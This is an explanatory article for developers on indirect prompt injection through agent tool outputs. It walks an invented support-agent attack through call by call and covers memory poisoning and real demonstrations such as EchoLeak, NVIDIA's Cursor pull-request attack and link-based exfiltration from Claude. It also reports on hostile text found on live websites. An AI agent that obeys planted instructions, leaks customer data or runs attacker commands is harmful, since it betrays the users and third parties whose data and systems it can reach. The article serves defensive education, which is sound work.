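# Indirect prompt injection through tool outputs, and how to train developers to recognise it

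## Agents, tools and the text a model reads

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system that takes in text and produces more text. The attacker doesn't need access to the software. They write an instruction into something the model will later read on another person's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a database entry, and the model may follow the instruction.

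The attack matters more now that developers give models tools. A model that only answers questions can mislead its reader, but one with access to a mailbox and a payment system can also leak data and spend money. Engineers call a system with this kind of access an agent, though people define the word in many ways. The software developer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is ordinary code that fetches information or changes something in the world. The harness is the program around the model that builds its input, runs the tools and enforces any permissions.

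### The support agent

The support agent, an invented example with ordinary parts, handles customer service for an online shop. A member of staff gives it a ticket number, and it reads the ticket, looks up the customer and works out what the shop owes. It then issues a refund if the shop's policy allows one and emails the customer an answer.

The agent has four tools.

| Tool | What it does | How far it reaches |
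|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Returns the text of a support ticket | Anyone can submit a ticket |
| get_customer | Returns a customer's record | Any customer's record, whoever wrote the ticket |
| send_email | Sends a message | Any address |
| issue_refund | Pays money back to a customer | The shop's own money |

Most developers would readily grant these permissions, since support staff do need to look up any customer and write to any address. But what a tool can do is a poor guide to which uses of it are proper. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two easily confused properties of a tool call. A call is valid if it fits the tool's interface, and it is authorised if the task, the purpose and the destination permit it. An email to a stranger is a valid call to send_email, but nothing in the tool determines whether the email is authorised.

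### The loop

The model cannot run any of these tools. It only produces text, some of which is a request containing a tool's name and values for its arguments. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in its developer documentation that every tool call is therefore a round trip in which the model outputs a request, the application runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues. Suppose a customer has written in about a kettle that arrived cracked.

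1. The harness sends the model its context, meaning all the text the model reads before it produces its next step. At this point the context holds the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the four tools, and the staff member's request to deal with the ticket.
2. The model replies with a request to call read_ticket.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the output, which is the customer's complaint, to the context.
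4. The harness sends the enlarged context back. The model reads the complaint along with everything else and asks for get_customer.
5. The harness adds the customer's record and sends the context again. The cycle repeats through issue_refund and send_email until the model replies without asking for a tool, and there the harness stops.

On each trip, the model receives the earlier material again along with the newest piece. In the Paris weather example in OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the application sends the model the tool definition, the original question, the model's tool call and the tool's output before the model writes its answer. Those earlier steps are the agent's short-term memory, as Willison points out, and without them the model could not finish a task of more than one step. The customer's complaint, which entered the context at step 3, is therefore still there when the model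 decides on the refund and when it writes the email, unless the harness has trimmed it. A tool output can affect any later step.

The provider executes some tools itself, and according to Anthropic, the application then mostly has to enable the tool and read the final answer. A developer who works this way can ship an agent without ever looking at a raw tool output.

### Roles, and the single sequence underneath

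The harness does not hand over the context as one undivided lump. It sends a list of messages, each with a label that programmers call a role. The system role marks the developer's standing instructions, and the user role marks what the person using the agent has typed. The tool role marks what a tool returned. (The model's own earlier replies have a role too, usually "assistant".)

Providers do not agree on this scheme. Anthropic has developers return a tool's output in a message with the user role, inside a block whose type marks it as a tool result. The kettle complaint from a member of the public and the request from the shop's employee therefore both arrive in user messages, and only the block type distinguishes them.

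Even where a separate tool role exists, it records the channel through which text arrived but not who wrote it. A delivery date that the shop's own code calculated and a paragraph that a stranger typed into the ticket form both get the label "tool".

Before the model processes anything, software turns the list of messages into one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model handles as numbers. Special marker tokens show where each role begins and ends. The standing instructions, the employee's request, the complaint and the markers are all in this sequence, and the model uses all of it to work out its next step. The role labels therefore give the model information about the text but cannot keep data separate from instructions.

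### Tools from elsewhere: the Model Context Protocol

The shop's developers could write all four tools themselves or plug in tools that other companies maintain. The usual way to plug in outside tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The Model Context Protocol project compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same shape of plug. Anthropic brought the protocol to wide attention in November 2024, and by May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was calling it the de facto standard in its guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). In July 2026 the maintainers announced a new version on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog and reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated builds fetch the same package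 repeatedly, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application and contains the harness. A server is a program that offers tools, on the same machine or across the internet, and the host connects to each server through a separate client. The host first requests a list of tools from every server. Each list gives every tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts, and the host merges the lists into one registry for the model. When the model calls a tool, the host routes the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. If a helpdesk company's server supplied read_ticket and a payment company's server supplied issue_refund, the model would still have one set of tools and one context.

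Whoever runs a server can write text that the model reads, even before the first call, because the tool descriptions also go into the context. Error messages go into the context too. The current Model Context Protocol specification, in *Tools* (2026), recommends that applications pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. In one of its examples, a tool rejects a departure date because the date must be in the future, and the model is supposed to act on the error message by choosing another date. Any account of the attack has to start from the fact that an agent would be useless if it took no direction at all from its tool outputs.

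The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not inspect the text that passes through it. Its documentation limits the standard to the exchange of context and leaves each application to decide how to use the model and manage the text. The specification says a human "should" be able to deny tool calls, which in a technical standard is only a recommendation. The NSA has highlighted the documentation's statement that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level," which leaves enforcement to whoever builds the harness.

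### Direct and indirect injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted some experiments with GPT-3, then a leading OpenAI model. He asked it to translate a passage into French, but the passage was an instruction to ignore the task and output something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. The next day, Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security flaw and named it "prompt injection".

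Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by joining a visitor's input to fixed text, so a visitor who types database syntax can change what the command does. Developers were building prompts for GPT-3 in the same way. A good remedy for SQL injection is to pass the command and the data to the database separately, and Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that such a separation now looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given the architecture of language models at the time.

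In Goodside's experiments the person typing was also the attacker, and early research mostly assumed the same. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by a third party, who plants hostile text where a model will retrieve it while serving someone else. They called this indirect prompt injection. They described passive delivery, in which the text sits on a public page until a search retrieves it, and active delivery, in which the attacker sends it, for example by email. They also demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

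Two facts separate the direct attack from the indirect one: who writes the hostile text, and who gets hurt.

In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile instruction. The victim is usually the company that runs the application. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, tested such attacks on 36 commercial applications and found 31 susceptible. They describe how an attacker could copy the instructions on which a company had built its product, or use the company's paid computing for other purposes.

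In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts a hostile instruction in content that the model reads while working for someone else. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the text. The harm falls on the user, their employer, or anyone whose data the agent can reach.

For the support agent, the user is the employee who assigns the ticket, not the customer, although people often call customers users too. The agent receives the customer's words as output from read_ticket, so a hostile instruction in a ticket would be an indirect injection. The same words would be a direct injection if the shop let customers chat with the agent themselves. Some attacks have features of both. Greshake and colleagues mention a trick in which a user copies text containing a hostile instruction from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot. The user enters the text, but the attacker wrote it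 and the user is the victim, as in an indirect attack, so it makes sense for a defender to treat it as one.

It is more difficult to say what makes a piece of text an injection. A customer's request, such as "please refund me", ought to influence the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining an injection as untrusted content that influences an agent beyond the authority granted to that content. A customer who writes a ticket has the authority to describe a problem and ask for a refund, but not to decide the shop's refund policy or choose whose record the agent opens. This definition is harder to apply than a search for suspicious phrases, because somebody first has to decide how much authority a ticket has, and few teams have written that down.

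### Threat models

Security engineers record such decisions in a threat model, which states who might attack a system, what they can control, what they want and what they could reach. A good threat model also lists what it leaves out. In Liu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker uses an application's public interface, can type anything into it, and cannot see how the application works inside. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who poison the outside resources that the application consults.

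Wang and colleagues study almost the reverse. Their attacker is a company that wants the user to approve its product on the agent's advice. It can write only the content attached to that product. It cannot change the user's instructions or the agent's tools and permissions, and it can neither read nor change the user's private data. With GPT-5 as the assistant and six language models playing the users, the hostile content raised approvals in every combination they tried, by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one test environment and 33.7 in the least affected one. Simulated shoppers may be easier to sway than real ones, so the figures are not a forecast of sales. A team that had tested its chat box against the attacker in Liu and colleagues' paper, and fixed every fault it found, would still not know how its agent handles a hostile product page.

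A threat model for the shop's support agent could have the same gap. If it considered only the box where employees type their requests, it would make the agent look safer than it is, because anyone can fill in the ticket form.

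## How an instruction in a tool output becomes an action

Suppose someone wants another customer's home address. They open the shop's ticket form and write a believable complaint about a late parcel. Below it they add a paragraph saying that handling the complaint also requires looking up the other customer and emailing that customer's record to the ticket's author. The attacker has no account on the shop's systems and never messages the agent directly. The attack can still succeed, but only if all four of these things happen: the text reaches a place the agent reads, an ordinary task retrieves it, the model treats it as an instruction, and the harness carries out the resulting tool calls with the agent's own permissions.

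### From placement to execution

Placement requires a field that the attacker can write in and that a tool will later return. The ticket form is an obvious one, but many tools also return text that people wouldn't think of as a message. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, point out that tools often return more than the agent needs. An agent that needs only an email address may call a tool that also returns a phone number, a postal address, a description and comments, and an attacker can use any of these that accept free text. A field that accepts only a date or an order number prevents placement, because an instruction in plain language won't fit. The shop can't restrict the complaint field in this way, since customers have to describe their problems in their own words.

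Attackers usually write without seeing the system. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a realistic attacker as someone who doesn't know the agent's design, its defences or the user's task, and who can't watch the agent run. Such an attacker has to write text that would work on many systems. The ticket's author has an easier task, because anyone can guess what a shop does with a complaint, and the attacker receives an email if the attack works. If no email arrives, the attacker can submit another ticket with different wording.

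The attacker relies on someone else's ordinary request to make the agent retrieve the text. Here, an employee asks it to deal with the ticket. An agent may never visit a hostile web page, but a support agent reads every ticket it gets. The harness can prevent this step by withholding the ticket's free text and passing on only, say, the order number and a complaint category. The agent would then be safe from this ticket but much less useful to the customer.

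Next, the model has to produce a tool call that serves the attacker. It may instead ignore the paragraph or point it out to the employee, and the same ticket can have different results on different runs. Developers can make compliance less likely but cannot rule it out. The attack can also succeed without any mistake by the model if the employee types "do whatever this customer wants", because that lets the ticket's author decide what the model does. He et al. exclude such cases from what their defence tries to stop. In their example, a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit, so the attacker only has to add an item.

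In the execution step, the harness must run the call and the tool must accept it. This step fails if the agent lacks the necessary tool or a person refuses to approve the call. It also fails if ordinary code rejects the call because its values break a rule that no ticket can change. For example, a harness that allowed get_customer only for the customer who opened the ticket would return an error for any other customer, however the model had interpreted the paragraph.

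### The same attack in symbols

Yu and colleagues describe an agent as a language model M with a set of tools F. The rest of their notation follows the loop from the previous section.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tᵤ | The user's task | The employee's request to deal with a ticket |
| Cᵢ | Tool call number i, with its arguments | read_ticket with a ticket number |
| Oᵢ | The observation, meaning the output of call number i | The text of the ticket |
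| Exec | Running a call, so that Oᵢ = Exec(Cᵢ) | The harness runs the tool |
| R | The final response | The report to the employee |

After n calls and no attack, the model writes its response from the task and everything that has happened since:

R = M(Tᵤ, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₙ, Oₙ))

Now let call number t return a tool output that contains an injected instruction. A prime (′) marks this output and everything that changes because of it. The next call becomes:

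C′ₜ₊₁ = M(Tᵤ, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₜ, O′ₜ))

The harness runs C′ₜ₊₁, which returns O′ₜ₊₁, and the run continues from there to a final response R′.

Only one item inside the brackets has changed. The employee's task, the model and all the earlier calls are the same. The notation also shows two weaknesses. M takes Tᵤ and the observations as inputs to one function, and nothing in the formula gives the employee's words more weight than the ticket's. Any ranking has to come from what the model learned in training. Exec receives only the call, not the reason for it, so it treats C′ₜ₊₁ like any other call.

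The formula makes the model look more predictable than it is. He and colleagues write the next action as a sample from a probability distribution that depends on the context, so an injected instruction raises the chance of a particular call without guaranteeing it. They also test separately whether the whole run achieved the attacker's goal. A test like this is necessary because a changed call doesn't prove an attack. For example, complaints about a cracked kettle and a late parcel will rightly lead to different calls.

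### The support agent, call by call

Here the employee has asked the agent to deal with ticket 4417, the one with the extra paragraph. The hostile text arrives with the first tool output, so t = 1.

| Context before the call | Call | What the harness adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the employee's request (Tᵤ) | C₁: read_ticket, for ticket 4417 | O′₁: a complaint about a late parcel, then a paragraph that presents looking up a second customer, and emailing the record to the ticket's author, as part of the case |
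| All of that, plus the ticket | C′₂: get_customer, for the second customer | O′₂: the second customer's name, address, phone number and orders |
| All of that, plus the second customer's record | C′₃: send_email, to the ticket's author, with the record in the message | O′₃: confirmation that the message has gone |
| All of that, plus the confirmation | None | Nothing more. The model writes R′, which tells the employee that it has answered the ticket, and the harness stops |

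With a legitimate ticket, the support agent's second call would have been get_customer for the ticket's author, and its third would have been an email to that author. The attacked run uses the same tools in the same order. He and colleagues distinguish attacks that need an additional tool, such as a payment during a task that only called for a summary, from attacks that only change the arguments of tools the task already needs. The attack on the support agent is of the second kind, which they consider harder to stop because a developer can't remove a tool that the legitimate task requires.

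The email's destination doesn't look odd either, because the agent writes to the ticket's author on every ticket. An engineer who read through a log of tool names and email addresses would find nothing unusual. In the terms of Dong and colleagues from the previous section, every call is valid, and the fault lies in their combination, which sends one customer's record to another customer.

The record in O′₂ is genuine, and nobody has tampered with the database. The prime means only that a run without the injection would have returned a different person's details. A developer who looks for corrupted data will find none in the steps after the ticket.

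### Why the model complies

A language model has no built-in barrier between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers train models to rank instructions by role, which makes some continuations less likely. But an agent has to act on some of the requests in its tool outputs, so the model must work out from the text which ones to follow.

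The model might recognise the paragraph as part of a tool output and follow it anyway, or mistake it for something the user wrote. Both errors would produce the same email, so the agent's actions alone cannot show which one occurred. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside the models to find out.

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to read some property from those numbers. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to identify roles. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one, unchanged, in the tags for five roles in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. Since only the tags differed, the probe could learn only what the tags do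 to the hidden states. If they had used real conversations, the probe might have learned the style instead of the tag, because text inside user tags nearly always sounds like a user. Given any token, the trained probe returns a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness".

They then tested four openly available models on text whose style conflicted with its tags. They put 200 real conversations entirely inside tool tags and measured Userness and Toolness in the messages that people had originally typed to a chatbot. If the tags had governed the representation, Userness would have fallen close to zero. In gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI, it fell only from 99.7% to 87.6%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it fell from 83.6% to 75.7%, and the other two models ended between 75.7% and 87.6%. Toolness stayed below 20% throughout.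 The probes responded to style even though they had learned nothing about it. Ye and colleagues conclude that these models represent "has a user tag" and "sounds like a user" as much the same thing, and that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict, which they call role confusion. On this account, a model would represent a paragraph of polite directions in a ticket much as it represents a request from the employee.

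To connect this with attacks, the researchers ran 1,000 trials in which an agent built on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page containing a command to upload a file of secrets. They kept the command the same but wrote 212 versions of the text around it. Some versions presented the command as the user's words, some as tool output, and some gave no hint of a role. They then measured the Userness of the command alone. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The probe reads hidden states that exist before the model writes any of its reply, so the measurement predicts whether the attack will succeed.

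Userness still predicted success when Ye and colleagues controlled for the role that each version declared. They needed this control because versions that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness, and these might have been better attacks for reasons unrelated to roles. In their regression, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high. They also devised an attack that imitates the model's private reasoning instead of a user, and it succeeded in 56–70% of their agent tests.

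However, the evidence linking Userness to ordinary injections comes from a single model, gpt-oss-20b, which is unusually susceptible. In a separate test of plain injections, it tried to send the secrets in 26% of trials, while the five other OpenAI models did so in 0–2%. One of those five, the larger gpt-oss-120b, still had a Userness of 85% for user-style text in tool tags. A model can evidently represent a command as the user's without carrying it out, so role confusion can't be the whole explanation.

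According to Ye and colleagues, the resistant models have learned what common attacks look like and refuse to upload secrets whoever seems to be asking. If that is right, requests that resemble ordinary work should succeed more often, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) compares crude requests for a dangerous action with requests that present the same action as a step needed to finish the user's task. Mistral-large attempted the action in 3% of runs with the crude request and 46% with the task-based one, and gemma-3-12b-it in 0% and 57%. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a request that belongs to the task also gives a model a better reason to comply. In a wider comparison of 27 models, the flagships attempted the action in 19% of cases on average, against 60% for cheaper models, and gemini-3.1-pro-preview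 never did.

The request in ticket 4417 is close to the harder version of this test because the support agent routinely looks up customers and sends emails, and the paragraph contains nothing as conspicuous as a file of secrets.

It is unclear whether better training could remove the weakness altogether. David C thinks it may never be possible to mitigate prompt injection completely. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* leaves open how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them. It contrasts a model with a drive-through worker, who would not hand over the money in the till just because a customer slipped the demand into an order. The worker knows what the job is and who is asking, and can fetch a manager when something seems wrong. A model has to use text partly written by the attacker to infer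 what its job is, who is asking and whether something is wrong.

### The confused deputy

A model that follows the wrong instruction only produces text. The leak happens because the harness and the tools act on that text, and each of them may be working as its programmers intended. Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

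The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

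Hardy argues that the code was correct when it was written. It became wrong when Tymshare granted the extra permission, although nobody had changed the part that wrote the debugging output. The compiler now had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that had installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular file.

The support agent has the same problem. The shop gives it credentials for the customer database and the mail server, but the ticket's author writes some of the text that determines how it uses them. When the model requests the second customer's record, the harness sends the request with the shop's valid credential, so the database accepts it. The `get_customer` code correctly returns the requested record, so a code review would find no bug. Changing the database password wouldn't help either, because the attacker never needed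 it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this as an authorized agent being used in a way that was not intended.

An injected instruction is harder to notice when it passes through more agents before reaching a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The agent reads a message requesting a payment and passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the original task was only to read. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and pays. It can confirm who is calling, but it cannot determine that a sentence in an email led to the call.

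Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three software libraries that developers build harnesses on: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none checked whether the values in a call were allowed before running it. When he gave LangChain a prepared call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, it ran the call against a simulated shop. A type check doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's account number is also in a valid format.

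Mellafe Zuvic's finding concerns defaults in specific versions, and developers can add the missing check themselves. He didn't test any live service, and Stripe's own servers may apply checks that the public code doesn't show. He offers a tool that fills the gap he describes, so he has an interest in the result, but a developer can verify the claim by reading the harness code that handles a call.

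Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for a file they were entitled to write, and the compiler would use that capability to write the debugging output. This works because the compiler's programmers know which output belongs to whom. In an agent, the model works out whose wishes a call serves, and it does so after reading the attacker's text. *Silent Egress* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the classical deputy, which is unsure which principal (the party it acts for) it is serving, and the agent, which is unsure what its principal intended. Asking the model whose authority it is using would not solve this, because an instruction that can change the call can also change the answer. Mellafe Zuvic therefore insists that the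 rules for checking a call must come from a source that no model output can influence.

Sources use the term "confused deputy" in slightly different ways. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a confused deputy attack that begins when a legitimate user asks for something the agent can reach but the user can't, such as every employee's salary. This attack involves no planted text. Attacks with and without planted text call for different checks, so trainers should say which kind they mean.

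David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that anyone assessing an agent that calls tools should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the shop, that means considering what a stranger could do with get_customer, send_email and issue_refund, which is much worse than mishandling a complaint.

### How an injected instruction persists

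The model rereads the paragraph in ticket 4417 before every later step, so the paragraph can fail at first and still work later, and a longer task gives the attacker more chances. If the model had a 10% chance of following it on each reading, and the readings were independent, the chance that it would do so at least once in five readings would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real readings aren't independent, because the same model is processing the same words, so the true figure would probably be lower.

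Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, looked for this effect in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with instructions planted in the tool outputs. They sorted the runs by length and by the round in which the hostile text first appeared. In four-round runs, the attack succeeded 60.5% of the time when the text first appeared in round one, 15.4% in round two, 5.9% in round three and 0% in round four. Wen and colleagues attribute the decline to the model having fewer steps left in which it could go wrong.

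Some of the decline may come from how the runs were grouped. If an instruction in the last output had caused another call, the run would have been longer and might have been put in a different group. The tasks may also differ in ways other than timing. Still, the pattern is worrying for the support agent, because it always reads the ticket first.

An instruction can also affect later tasks. Some harnesses keep a memory, a store of notes from which they add text to the context in later sessions. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out three conditions for an attack through memory. The agent must write something derived from the hostile text into memory, a later task must retrieve it, and the retrieved note must change what the agent does. The note need not repeat the attacker's words, because the software that writes memories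 may summarise or rephrase the hostile text.

The support agent described so far has no memory. Suppose the shop adds one so that the agent can learn how staff like to handle recurring problems. An attacker might then submit a ticket containing a supposed rule for future cases, such as sending a copy of every reply about a certain product to an outside address. If the agent stores this as one of the shop's own conventions, the rule will remain even if staff delete the ticket, and it could then affect customers who have had no contact with the attacker.

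*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases in pairs of sessions. In the first session, an agent came across a hostile rule in outside material. The researchers then removed the material, kept the agent's memory and began a new session with an ordinary task. In the paper's example, an imported note names a different company as the recipient of reimbursements, and the agent later puts that company into a routine expense summary. Across four combinations of agent and model, agents that had stored a rule from outside material followed it in 59–76% of later tasks. In an average of 56% of these tasks, the agent followed the rule, finished its assigned task and showed no sign of trouble, so a user would have had little reason to investigate.

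These percentages cover only cases in which the agent had already stored the rule in memory. The first session also included an explicit request that the agent adopt a working convention, which made storage more likely. The tests therefore measure how much a stored rule influences the agent, but not how often an ordinary ticket would lead it to store one.

An instruction stored in an agent's memory can persist for many sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traces one that entered memory from an email in the first session. The memory system was still supplying it to the agent before the twentieth session, because it had stored the text in a section that it includes in every context.

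A model may refuse a hostile instruction but still leave it in its memory files. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that this sometimes happened in experiments with two agent systems and four models. A later session, or a weaker model using the same files, could still act on the instruction. A developer who checks only whether the agent obeyed the ticket that day would record such a case as a successful defence.

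## Attacks found in products and on the web

The attack on ticket 4417 is invented, but researchers have carried out similar attacks on real products, and other people have planted hostile text on real websites. Trainers should distinguish these two kinds of evidence. A demonstration shows that an attack can work on a particular product, but the researcher usually chose the target, the user's request and the settings. Hostile text on a website shows that somebody tried an attack, but there is usually no sign that any agent obeyed it.

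### Demonstrations by researchers

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Anyone who could email an employee could send the hostile text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched for relevant material and could pass the attacker's email to the model as a search result, along with genuine emails. The employee didn't have to open the attacker's email or click on anything.

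Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and could put links and images in its answers. The injected instruction made the model place confidential text from its context in the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image to display it, and that request sent the text to the attacker.

Microsoft had several defences against this, and Aim Security got around each of them. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email was written as if to a person and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed links to outside sites but missed links written in one particular way. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but some approved Microsoft services would fetch content from elsewhere. Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it said no customer had been harmed. The most useful detail for training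 is that the attack needed no tool for sending messages, so a developer who reviewed only the tools that send data would have missed it.

Coding agents are more useful to an attacker because they can run commands on a developer's machine. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes an attack that the company presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. The hostile text was on GitHub, where developers share code. Outsiders can often open issues there to report problems, or pull requests to propose changes to the code. Cursor, a popular coding agent, had standing instructions that encouraged it to read both.

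The researchers set up a fake Python library as the target and opened an issue about a fault in a Windows feature that didn't exist. The issue included a command supposedly needed to reproduce the fault. They first tried the attack on a demonstration version of Anthropic's computer-use agent, which reads the screen through screenshots. When the user asked for help with the open issues, the agent ran the command, which gave the researchers remote control of the machine. Anthropic had released this version with a warning about prompt injection and advice to run it only in an isolated environment.

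Cursor warned the user that the command in the same issue would download and run code from elsewhere, and refused to run it. The researchers then moved the command from the issue's text into the installation script of a Python package, and opened a pull request that added the package to the library's dependencies. When the user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it fetched the proposed changes and installed the dependencies so that it could test the changes. The script ran during the installation and again gave the researchers control of the machine.

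This second attack relied on the user having let Cursor run commands without asking. NVIDIA does not report a fix from Cursor's maker. NVIDIA recommends turning off automatic execution or limiting it to approved commands, and keeping fully autonomous agents on isolated machines with little access to data or the network. These measures limit the damage but don't make the agent better at judging a pull request.

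Whether the pull request was a prompt injection is debatable. The issue contained an instruction that a trainer can point to, whereas the pull request mostly relied on the agent doing what reviewers often do. Willison (2026) describes a similar dispute about an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had got the agent to unpack an archive and run code that loaded a hostile file from it. A reader objected that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed, calling it "more of a confused environment attack". An engineer trained only to look for suspicious sentences would probably approve NVIDIA's pull request too.

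Willison also describes three demonstrations from the summer of 2026 that a trainer could use as shorter exercises.

| Agent and researcher | Who could write the text | What carried it | What the agent could do | What happened | What was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot for Word, Håkon Måløy | Anyone whose document an employee might use as source material | The text of that document | Change the employee's draft | Hidden instructions altered the draft and copied themselves into it, so the draft could pass them on | Microsoft had 144 days before publication, but no measure yet covers the whole class of attack |
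| Claude's chat assistant, Ayush Paul | The owner of a website | A web page that the assistant fetched | Use memories of past chats and open links | The website learned the user's name, home city and employer | Anthropic stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched |
| A test assistant built on OpenClaw, Fernando Irarrázaval | Anyone who emailed it | An email | Reveal secrets stored on its machine | About 6,000 attempts failed to obtain the secret | There was no successful attack to fix |

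The Claude case shows how data can leak through a tool that seems only to read. Anthropic had already stopped the assistant from opening addresses the model made up, so an attacker could not simply have it add private data to the end of a link. But the assistant could still open links on pages it had fetched. Paul set up a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and asked the assistant to spell out its user's name by following them. He could then read the name from the list of pages the assistant had requested.

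Trainers should include the failed email challenge, because a course containing only successful attacks would make agents look more fragile than they are. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands in response to an email. Willison thinks the result suggests that the developers' training has made these attacks much harder. He also warns that 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by someone with a better method, and he still wouldn't deploy an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

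### Hostile text on live websites

Anyone can put a prompt injection on a web page without first finding a target. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for such injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. The archive includes blogs, forums and comments but leaves out most social media, because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling.

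Google searched in three stages. A program first looked for familiar phrases, such as commands for a model to disregard its instructions. Google then used Gemini, its language model, to assess what each passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results. The later stages were necessary because most of the first stage's matches came from harmless articles about prompt injection.

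Much of what remained was fairly mild. Some site owners wanted to change an assistant's tone as a joke, or to have it add useful context to a summary. Others wanted it to recommend their business or to leave the site alone. One page directed AI visitors to a second page that would never finish loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files on a user's machine, but most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

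The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute figures, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The monthly snapshots also vary in size, and unless Google corrected for this, part of the rise could come from a larger snapshot in February. The search started from well-known phrases, so it was more likely to find crude attacks than polite paragraphs that present the attacker's goal as part of the job. Such paragraphs can be more effective, as the previous section explained. Google acknowledges that its method might miss uncommon wording.

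The security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* in the same week. It examines ten live sites where similar phrases had triggered the company's monitoring. One page contained instructions to pay $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained instructions to send donations to a payment link. Others contained requests for secret keys or a command to delete files. Most of the sites hid the text from human visitors, for example in code comments or in letters one pixel high, but the deletion command was in plain view.

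Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using indirect injection, and he sees text shared by several sites as a sign of organised tooling. His examples could also be read as less serious. One site had instructions for assistants to refuse questions about its content and write a poem about corn instead. Another had instructions to credit the site's author and keep repeating the word "cows". The page with the request for a secret key also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of an exercise. Google would probably have classified several of the ten as pranks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

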